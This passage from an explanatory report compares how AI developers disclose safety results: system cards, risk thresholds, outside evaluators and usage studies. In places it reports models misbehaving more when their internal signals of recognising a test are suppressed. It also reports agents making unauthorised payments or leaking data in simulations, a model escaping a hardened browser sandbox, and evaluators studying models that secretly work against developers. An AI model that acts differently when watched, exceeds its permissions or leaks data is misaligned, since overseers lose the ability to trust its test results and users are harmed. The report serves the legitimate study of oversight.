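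Experiments on a model's internal workings give more direct evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A developer could publish such a result next to the ordinary score to show how much the score depends on the model recognising the test.

### Results before and after safeguards

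Readers also need to know which version of a model produced a score. A developer may test a model before training it to refuse requests, after that training, or as the finished product with all its filters. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay for the research organisation FAR AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results from both before and after they apply safeguards.

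Tests run before safeguards are added show how much damage the model could do if someone removed its protections by jailbreaking, retraining or stealing it. Tests run afterwards show whether the protections work. A developer that publishes only the later results may make a weak model look well protected. If the model knows almost nothing about chemical weapons, its refusals prevent little harm, and the same safeguards might fail badly on a more knowledgeable successor.

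The essay includes a small demonstration with four models, all now old. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge by asking chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models helped.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it helped with |
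| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Only GPT-4o combined a lot of knowledge with frequent compliance. Judged by knowledge alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, while judging by refusals alone makes o1 look no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a jailbroken o1 would know far more. The essay sorts the models using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it describes as arbitrary. Lowering the knowledge cut-off to 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the group with limited knowledge into o1's group. GPT-4o would still stand out with any compliance cut-off from 15% to just under 50%.

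A developer might object that publishing how dangerous a model is without its safeguards tells criminals which model to steal. Bowen and colleagues allow for more limited disclosure, but they want companies at least to state whether a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test the model without safeguards under strict security. The public would learn less, but someone outside the company could still check its claim.

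"Before" is also hard to define. OpenAI worked on Astra's behaviour from its first training data to its last stage of training, so the finished model never existed without safeguards. Developers can avoid this problem by training a separate version that rarely refuses, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5 when it tested how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The developer then has to describe that version properly, and Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic never clearly defined the "low-refusal" versions of its earlier models.

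The public may only encounter a model through finished products, but one model can be used in many of them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions used on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds its own product on a Claude model writes its own instructions, so its customers may not get that benefit.

OpenAI's Astra card shows what the paired results add. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI then gave both models the policy that users get by default, which covers when to ask the user for permission, and the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy cut Sol's failures by more than half but only slightly reduced Astra's, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks (4.3% before and 4.5% after). A reader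 who saw only the second pair of figures could not tell that nearly all of Astra's advantage came from the model itself.

### Comparing one developer's card with another's

Investors can compare two companies' revenue with some effort, but they can rarely compare safety scores because each developer uses its own tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 public AI safety benchmarks since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Two companies that both report results on "harmful requests" may use different prompts, policies and graders, and no common benchmark has yet solved this problem.

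The documents also differ in form. The next table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 with 2025 documents from four other developers: Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's for Llama 4, xAI's for Grok 4, and the safety results that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model alongside a paper in *Nature*. Those four developers have since released newer models, so their rows don't show what they publish now.

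| Developer and model | Safety tests covered | Form of the results | Sample sizes and error ranges | Published at release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Harmful requests, over-refusal, jailbreaks, hallucination, prompt injection | Absolute scores beside those of older models | Both, for some tests | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Harmful requests, over-refusal, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Mostly relative to Opus 5 in the summary | Margin of error for at least one test | Yes |
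| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Harmful requests, over-refusal, tone | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Neither | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Descriptions of tests for severe risks | Words, no scores | Neither | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, dishonesty | Absolute scores | No error ranges | No, six weeks later |
| DeepSeek, R1 (September 2025) | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Absolute scores with and without an outside filter | Sample size for its own test set | No, eight months later |

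DeepSeek's entry shows that a developer can change its practice quickly. In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation of R1. Two months later, DeepSeek published results with and without its filter, close to what the essay had asked for. By then, people had been downloading and using the model for most of a year.

Relative results are the hardest to use because readers don't know the starting rate, as with OpenAI's 65% cut in poor responses. They are also what most people hear about, because they fit easily into an announcement. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that its November 2026 models matched or beat recent versions on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour. The article gives no scores for these measures.

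Announcements can also be more flattering than the cards. The safety summary near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the model's record score on an alignment test and its better resistance to prompt injection. In the card, published the same day, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests and got worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The company deserves credit for publishing those results, but people who read only the announcement's summary will miss them. OpenAI similarly disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card that both new models had become easier to jailbreak, and that it had responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests.

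### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

A system card mostly describes a model at launch, but developers keep changing models afterwards. The GPT-5 addendum reports that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% for the August 2025 version to 52% for the October version. If OpenAI used all 4,000 or so questions both times, the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points, so the model probably got slightly worse.

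In May 2025 OpenAI had started a web page for this kind of change. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the launch was a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. In its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), OpenAI noted that system cards describe a model at launch, and promised to share metrics "on an ongoing basis" and to update the page "periodically", but set no schedule.

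The hub covered four areas: forbidden content (including over-refusal), jailbreaks, hallucination, and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. Visitors could compare OpenAI's models on each test. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI scored each model against only the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt, which is stricter than averaging over all of them. OpenAI described the results as a snapshot from a subset of its safety tests.

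OpenAI apparently updated the page at least once. The launch version, dated 14 May 2025, does not mention the Production Benchmarks, the harder tests that OpenAI later built from real conversations. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a tutorial that was online by February 2026, lists them among the hub's tests, along with a newer version of SimpleQA. Neither document shows when OpenAI last updated the hub or which models it now covers, so we cannot conclude from them that the company has abandoned it.

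OpenAI also now has a page called *Deployment safety*, which lists new system cards and additions to old ones, including an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't describe this page as a replacement for the hub. The cards have change logs, and Astra's had six entries by the end of September. These are improvements on a document that is never updated after launch. However, most of the entries record corrections, clarifications and new products. To know whether Astra is as safe in November as it was in September, a reader would need results from the same tests run again on the current version.

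## Safety levels and what developers say about them

Tests can also show that a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and the developer may then announce a new safety level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first model to receive that rating from the company. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers. The rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, and OpenAI's rules allow the release of a model with this rating if the company judges that its safeguards are good enough.

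### From a written threshold to a rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of risk, so it needs safeguards even during development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes these definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve companies' policies.

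For cyberattacks, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can build working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

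OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber capabilities, in February 2026, and gave it that rating as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

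Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built a second test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

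These results informed the rating but didn't determine it, because the threshold has no pass mark. The expert assessments that OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system, but the first way to reach Critical requires "many" systems, so someone had to judge whether success on those two made success on many others likely. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

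OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards include automatic monitors that can stop a task, and OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra's system card includes some test results for the safeguards, but OpenAI has not published a number that would count as sufficient.

### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

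Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, but the policy does not use those labels.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons that could be at least as destructive as Covid-19. For example, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

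Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model therefore needs protections at what Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls against theft of the model. Unlike OpenAI's High rating, which applies to the model, ASL-3 applies to the protections.

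The range between CB-1 and CB-2 is wide. A model that has just become useful to a science graduate gets the same rating as one that can do nearly everything a world-leading specialist can. If Opus 5.5 and its successor both fall in this range, the rating won't show how much more dangerous the successor is.

Crossing CB-2 might also change less than its definition suggests. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter and would probably require security that even well-funded attackers could not easily defeat, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

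Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. For every threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

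Risk Reports are perhaps the closest of developers' safety documents to quarterly accounts, since they have a schedule and a stated coverage date, but they don't have to contain comparable figures. Anthropic (2026) describes them in its policy's change log as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy calls for an analysis and doesn't require a number. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

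### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three frameworks are described here as of December 2025, when METR compared them. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels. Each is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if it had no safeguards. Some levels concern misuse, and others concern automated AI research or models that act against their developers' intentions.

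Meta has moderate, high and critical thresholds, based on how much a model would help someone carry out specific threat scenarios. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it. xAI relies more on benchmark scores. Its framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize", which is a weak commitment. METR found conditions for halting a model's development in eight of the twelve policies, but not in xAI's.

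The thresholds for weapons show how hard it is to compare ratings across companies:

| Developer and threshold | Who gets help from the model | What the model helps them do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
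| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale, including with radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Meta, first outcome | People with low or moderate skill | Acquire known weapons of medium impact |

OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A model that helps a novice create a weapon, but not use it, could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so there is no level to compare with Astra's Critical rating, and the rating doesn't establish that Astra is better at hacking than Claude.

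### What a level leaves out

Safety levels rank risks. OpenAI's Critical level is worse than High, but OpenAI hasn't defined how much worse, so the two can't be added or averaged. A model rated High for biology and Critical for cyberattacks has no meaningful average rating, and neither does a developer's range of models. This is one reason a company can't report a single safety level each quarter as it reports revenue.

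A level also does not measure how many people use the model or how often it causes harm. Suppose one in a million weekly users of a High model gets past its safeguards and obtains dangerous help. With 10 million users, that is ten people a week. If use grows to 100 million people, it is 100 a week, and the model is still rated High. The thresholds cover only catastrophes, not harms such as bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis.

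The service can even become safer when the level goes up. OpenAI tested Astra and found it more capable of cyberattacks than Sol, but also more likely to refuse to help with them. If the safeguards work well enough, customers could do less damage with the Critical model than with the High one. Checking whether they actually do less would require harm rates and incident reports.

An outsider can learn from a safety level that a developer believes a model has a specific dangerous ability, and which safeguards should follow. Most investors learn less than that from a risk factor. A change of level may also explain a delay, as it partly did with Astra.

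### Developers write and revise their own thresholds

Each developer defines its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and loses money if a release is late. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They normally inform the board afterwards, and need its approval only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

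Some revisions came at suspicious times. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, then put ASL-3 into use for the first time later that month. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

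Anthropic has since changed the research threshold twice. A model now reaches it by replacing all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the speed of progress, so that one year brings two years of normal progress. For example, if a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, the second route requires a year's progress equal to the gain from an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

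In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not cross the threshold, since that might not double the speed of progress. In July it added that progress must actually accelerate, so it is not enough for AI to keep progress steady when it would otherwise have halved. Both changes ruled out readings that would have made the threshold easier to cross.

There is also evidence that Anthropic does not simply move a threshold whenever a model gets close. In February it published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the model was below the threshold that required such an analysis. In November, after tightening the wording of the research threshold, it still warned investors that it might soon cross that threshold. If it does, the July policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions.

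Anthropic lists what changed in every version, which is what the SEC expects from a company that changes a business metric. OpenAI has been less specific about its next revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it gave no new thresholds. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

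The more serious complaint is about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3 does not include that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that removing it broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

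Anthropic replies that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also argues that fixed tests and lists of controls soon go out of date. GovAI accepts part of this, since it would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

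OpenAI's Astra is the best evidence that a developer can hold itself to its own threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI also had something to gain from a Critical rating, which signals to customers that the model is unusually powerful.

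### Embedded evaluators

Developers also reply that outsiders already check their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in September when he pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would report incidents, examine how Anthropic trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

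On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR would see much of that evidence and publish its own conclusions. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories they agreed on in advance.

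Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a less obvious choice for an independent check. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie.

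METR's independence is also in dispute. It discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's size may be less of a problem now, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But the money doesn't give METR any power over Anthropic, which still sets its own safety levels.

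In October, OpenAI fired three employees who it said had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and plans to publish two reports.

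Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator the material it needs for a particular assessment, which is less than an employee can access. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

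## Reports on what people use AI systems for

A model's safety level stays the same however people use it. Learning how they use it requires analysing their conversations, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic published a large analysis of this kind in 2024 and OpenAI followed in 2025. Both companies have released new figures several times in 2026.

### Volume and content

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. It also gives figures on what the messages were about, such as the 4.2% that concerned computer programming.

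Token counts are an even worse guide to content than message counts, because some uses take far more text than others. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared work conversations by what they produced. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. One app-building conversation therefore uses as many tokens as at least fifteen explanations. If a small group of programmers starts building more apps, total tokens can jump even though everyone else uses Claude as before.

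### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to analyse conversations without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works roughly like this:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations.
2. A model records features of each one, such as its language and topic, and leaves out private details. It might reduce a long exchange to "asks how to fix a leaking tap".
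3. Clio converts each topic summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. The leaking tap ends up near "wants to unblock a sink", although the two summaries have hardly a word in common.
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, such as "Home plumbing repairs".
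6. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They concede that they can't guarantee privacy mathematically, because the descriptions are free text. Outside researchers have since challenged the system's privacy in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output.

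*CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group that Clio would discard. Such a cut-off protects people with unusual problems but also hides rare dangers. If one conversation in 50,000 were about poisoning somebody, a sample of a million would contain about 20 such conversations, too few to meet the cut-off, while a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 2,000 of them in that time. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

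Cost is not much of an obstacle to running a system like this, since Anthropic spent about $49 analysing 100,000 conversations in 2024. Developers more likely publish so little because competitors could learn from usage data who their customers are, a concern Tamkin and colleagues mention.

### How the ChatGPT study sorted messages

Clio derives its groups from the data, whereas Chatterji and colleagues started with 24 fixed categories, which they combined into seven topics. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. After software removed personal details, a small version of GPT-5 assigned each message a category based on its text and up to ten earlier messages. Nobody on the research team saw the messages.

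A fixed list of categories makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but a use nobody had thought of ends up under "other" or in the closest category. Clio is better at finding new uses, though its groups may differ between runs, so it is harder to tell whether a use has grown.

Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifier on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which three people also labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

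κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. For the seven topics, the model scored 0.56 against the people's most common choice, while the people averaged 0.47 against one another. If chance alone produced agreement 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.56 would mean agreement on about 65% of messages. The model did at least as well as a person would, but the boundaries between topics are unclear, so small differences between their shares don't mean much.

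### The main reports

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. The latest version, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October. The table compares its coverage with that of the 2025 study and Anthropic's analyses:

| Report | Sample | Period | Products covered | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clio paper | 1 million conversations | 2024 | Claude.ai, free and Pro plans | Business plans, API |
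| *How People Use ChatGPT* | One message from each of 1.1 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business and education plans, under-18s, logged-out users, banned accounts, deleted chats, users who opted out of model training |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million conversations | 5 to 12 February 2026 | Claude.ai, Anthropic's own API | Claude bought through other companies' clouds |
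| Economic Index, June 2026 | Some conversations from every day | Spring 2026, including April and May | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code, Anthropic's own API | Claude bought through other companies' clouds |
| Signals, October 2026 | 1 million messages a month | July 2024 to September 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise plans, the coding tool Codex, under-18s |

In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of ChatGPT messages, writing 21.4% (down from 34.1% in July 2024) and seeking information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Work-related messages made up 32.2%. OpenAI warns that Signals probably understates business and technical use because of its exclusions, and publishes separate figures on companies' use.

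The June Economic Index sorts conversations by what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal use rose from around 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. One of Anthropic's narrower studies, from 5 November, covers 207,049 sessions of research use, and data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

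Microsoft has also published an analysis of 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. Its researchers found that health was the main topic on phones, while work and technology dominated on desktop computers during office hours. Companies other than these three may have published similar reports.

The reports appear almost quarterly, though Anthropic's schedule is less regular. It published editions of the Index in January, March and June 2026, and in mid-November its web page for the Index still listed 26 June as the last update. Some releases are also growth announcements. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a post about Signals data, is mostly about how much more people use ChatGPT and in how many more places.

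### How categories change the answer

Two reports can give very different figures for coding. Chatterji and colleagues compare the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages about programming with 33% for Claude, a figure from an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute part of the gap to differences between the users. But the Claude study also counted only requests that might be part of someone's job, and leaving out requests for things like recipes and birthday poems raises the share for coding.

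Anthropic's own reports also differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that coding was the top use of Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%. In the June report, code and technical work account for only about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. Some programmers had probably moved to Claude Code, and the two reports cover slightly different products. The categories also changed. For example, if someone asks why a program keeps crashing and Claude explains the mistake, the task is coding but the output is an explanation.

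In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports that coding help makes up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Even that figure may include non-coding requests, since the first version of Signals combined programming with mathematics and data analysis under "technical help".

The differences matter more for safety when they concern emotional support. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They contrast this with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, in which therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from online forums and articles. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed their spreadsheet, so his ranking almost certainly overstates this use.

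The 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection probably understates how often people turn to AI for emotional support. Under the instructions Chatterji and colleagues published for their classifier, "Im feeling worried" belongs in that category, but "Give me tips for reducing stress" belongs under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" belongs under games and role play, which had 0.4% of messages. An anxious person's messages could therefore fall into any of the three categories, depending on the phrasing. The classifier also labels only the last message it sees, so if someone describes their despair for an hour and then asks for help with an email to their boss, the conversation may be counted under writing. In the WildChat test, the model chose self-expression, the topic that includes relationships, less often than people did.

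Signals makes this use harder to see. In the data dictionary for the first version, OpenAI classed health questions under practical guidance and relationships under self-expression, and the topic tables gave totals only for these broad categories. If requests for medical advice doubled while requests for tutoring fell by the same number, the share for practical guidance would not change.

Counting users instead of messages can change how common a use appears as much as the choice of category does. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* covers an OpenAI report from January 2026, in which just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare, but one in four regular users, or some 200 million people, sent at least one such message a week. These figures are compatible. Users sent about 26 messages a week each in July 2025, and if a quarter of them sent five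 about health, those messages would make up about 5% of the total.

### Exposure and harm

A topic share, like any content-level figure, measures exposure to possible harm rather than harm itself. Suppose 10% of one chatbot's conversations concern health and 0.1% of its health answers are dangerous. For a second chatbot, both figures are 2%. Dangerous health answers then occur in 0.01% of the first chatbot's conversations and 0.04% of the second's. The second chatbot's rate is four times as high, even though a smaller share of its conversations concern health.

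Exposure figures can still help a developer decide where to look. The January health report also found that seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, which suggests that many people have no doctor to ask when they turn to ChatGPT. That share is about what one would expect if people asked their questions at random times, since a clinic open ten hours a day from Monday to Friday is closed for 70% of the week.

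Both companies have tried to measure the quality of answers as well as their topics. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether users seemed satisfied, based on their next messages. Its kappa against human labels was 0.14, barely better than chance, and the human labelers' kappa with one another was only 0.20. When users had clicked the thumbs-down button, the classifier was about as likely to call the exchange good as bad. Since January, the Economic Index has included a measure of how successful Claude was at each task, which Anthropic (2026) produces by asking Claude. Neither measure would be a safety metric even if it were perfect, because a convincing scam email written for a swindler would score well on both.

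The exclusions in the ChatGPT study also make it less useful for judging safety. Leaving out children and deleted chats protects privacy and is reasonable in a study of economic value, but children are among the people for whom a bad answer could matter most. The study also leaves out accounts that OpenAI has banned, such as those of fraudsters it has caught, and one would expect to find the most deliberate misuse there.

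The tools used to study how people use AI systems can also detect misuse, as Anthropic's use of Clio shows. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that it can trace results to individual accounts, and it limits access to a small number of authorised staff. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

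Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find what Anthropic's safety classifiers were missing. The classifiers flagged 60% of a group of conversations about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group involving unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. These are examples from 2024 rather than a regular series, and Claude did not necessarily comply in the unflagged conversations. But they concern a specific weakness in a safeguard without identifying users, and would be more useful to an outsider than another year of figures on recipes and emails.

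### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check much of OpenAI's method. Chatterji and colleagues published most of their instructions to the classifier and released its labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages, so other researchers can see where the classifier makes mistakes. According to *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the monthly tables are free to download and reuse. OpenAI adds a little random noise to the numbers so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message.

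Outsiders can't draw their own sample of private conversations, and public collections are a poor substitute. Tamkin and colleagues found that one collection, WildChat, contains many requests for prompts to use in image generators, while another, LMSYS, has more people testing what models can and will do. Neither has the same mix of topics as Claude.ai.

Open tables let outsiders catch discrepancies. Search Engine Journal noticed that the 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025, although both use the same instructions and the same three subcategories. The sampling differs somewhat, and the study averaged its shares over 28 days, but OpenAI's release doesn't explain a gap of nearly six points. Each new version of Signals also revises the figures for earlier months. Only OpenAI could run both methods on the same messages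 to find out which figure is more accurate.

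## How often signs of harm appear in real use

Topic shares show where harm could occur. To estimate how often it occurs, a company has to judge each case in a random sample, as social media companies have done for years. Facebook (2021) called this estimate prevalence and described it as the company's most important metric. Of the hate speech Facebook removed at that time, its software found more than 97% before any user reported it, but that figure didn't measure how much hate speech the company had missed.

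### Prevalence on social media

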